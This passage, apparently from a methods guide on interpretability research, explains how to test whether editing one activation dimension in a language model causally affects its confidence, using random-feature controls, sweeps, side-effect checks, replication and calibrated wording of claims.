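| None | 48.23 | 49.20 | 48.23 |
| Chosen features | 49.20 | 52.41 | 51.77 |
| The same number of random features | 47.80 | 46.84 | 52.30 |
| Chosen features, opposite sign | 46.62 | 47.27 | 46.95 |

Editing the chosen features raised the Vietnamese score by 3.5 points, or 11 problems, and the opposite edit lowered it. But editing random features raised it by 4.1 points, and without that control the first two results would have looked like a success. The Korean result is more convincing because editing random features lowered the score there. In Thai, the gain was only three problems.

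Pushing the model's state along a direction tests whether dimension $k$ is just one entry of whatever the model uses. The experimenter takes the direction from the average state on unsure search prompts to the average on sure ones, pushes along it by the same length as the edit to dimension $k$, and then repeats the push without the direction's entry for $k$. If both pushes work equally well and much better than editing $k$ alone, the claim should be about the direction.

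### Both signs, side effects and a second model

A sweep might use −4, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 4 standard deviations of dimension $k$. Lowering the dimension should reduce the lead, and a larger change should have a larger effect, at least near zero. If raising and lowering both reduce the lead, the edit is probably just disturbing the model. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a similar check for learned features. They push each feature by three different amounts and keep it only if the median effect per unit is positive. The result of a search can also depend on the size of the disturbance. When Méloux and colleagues varied the noise on GPT-2 Small's token embeddings from 0.01 to 5, the set of important connections changed, and the results were least consistent around 0.2.

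If the model normally relies on variation in dimension $k$, setting $k$ to its average should reduce the lead on prompts where $k$ is usually high and increase it where $k$ is usually low. A null result would not contradict a positive result from raising $k$. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains this using two components, A and B. If either is enough to produce a behaviour, adding A works, but removing A changes nothing because B still produces it. The pattern reverses when the behaviour needs both, so that removing A breaks it but adding A alone does nothing.

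An edit can also make a model look certain by damaging it, for example by making it repeat one word. Checking for damage by measuring perplexity on 100 ordinary passages and accuracy on 200 unrelated questions, with and without the edit, takes 600 runs. *PatchBench* (2026), which tests four steering methods, uses MMLU for the unrelated questions and chooses each method's settings beforehand on separate validation prompts. Counting unreadable answers helps catch the kind of parsing errors that misled Nguyen at first.

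This check can only detect fairly large damage. If the edit randomly switches 20 of the 200 answers between right and wrong, the net change in correct answers has a standard deviation of about 4.5 questions, or 2.2 percentage points. A measured drop of 2 points would therefore be weak evidence of damage, and measuring no drop would not rule out a true loss of 3 or 4 points.

The experimenter should repeat the search on a second model, preferably from another family, rather than edit the dimension with the same index. The search method, the size of the edit in standard deviations, the measure and the test prompts should stay the same. If no single dimension passes but the direction works again, the finding about certainty may be general even though the finding about a single dimension is not.

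### Wording the result

Researchers often describe such results in stronger terms than their experiments justify. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sorted claims into three levels in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A first-level claim is that a unit "correlates with" or "predicts" something. A second-level claim is that changing the unit "affects" something. A third-level claim is that the unit "encodes", "represents" or "controls" it, or is "the" mechanism. An edit usually supports only a second-level claim.

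Joshi and colleagues found 186 claims in 50 papers. Of the 185 they could score, 53.5 percent used wording from a higher level than the method supported (95 percent interval 44 to 63). Language models classified the claims, and seven of them agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. The share falls to 47 percent if phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as convention. The researchers stress that the share measures wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

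*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is perhaps too pessimistic about the third level, where it also places questions about what would have happened on one particular prompt. Anyone can run the same prompt with and without an edit, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice. It is harder to show that an explanation is the only one that fits. The paper gives an example of a small network in which two units both copy the input, and either is enough to produce the output. An explanation that mentions only the first unit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, as does one that mentions only the second. We can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one, because they are equally simple.

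For the invented claim, each level of evidence would support a sentence like the one beside it.

| Evidence | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Only the first search | "Raising dimension $k$ at layer 12 increased the first choice's lead on the ten prompts we searched. We have not tested other prompts." |
| A fixed test on new prompts | "Raising it by two standard deviations increased the lead by 0.30 logits on average across 50 new templates (95% interval 0.16 to 0.44)." |
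| Controls as well | "This was more than for any of 20 dimensions of similar size, and searches with shuffled labels rarely found an effect as large." |
| Sweep and side effects as well | "The lead rose and fell with dimension $k$, on right and wrong answers alike. We detected no loss of fluency or of accuracy on unrelated questions." |
| An effect from setting it to its average | "On these prompts, the size of the lead depends partly on how dimension $k$ varies." |
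| A second model | "The same search found a dimension that passed these tests in both models we tried." |

None of these sentences uses the label "the certainty dimension" for $k$. Joshi and colleagues point out that such a label depends on the examples behind it, because if honest texts in a dataset are also formal, the data can't show whether a unit tracks honesty or formality. A model's surest answers probably concern familiar facts, so $k$ might track familiarity instead of certainty. To separate the two, the experimenter could use unfamiliar prompts that are easy to continue, such as a repeated list of made-up words, and familiar prompts with several good continuations.
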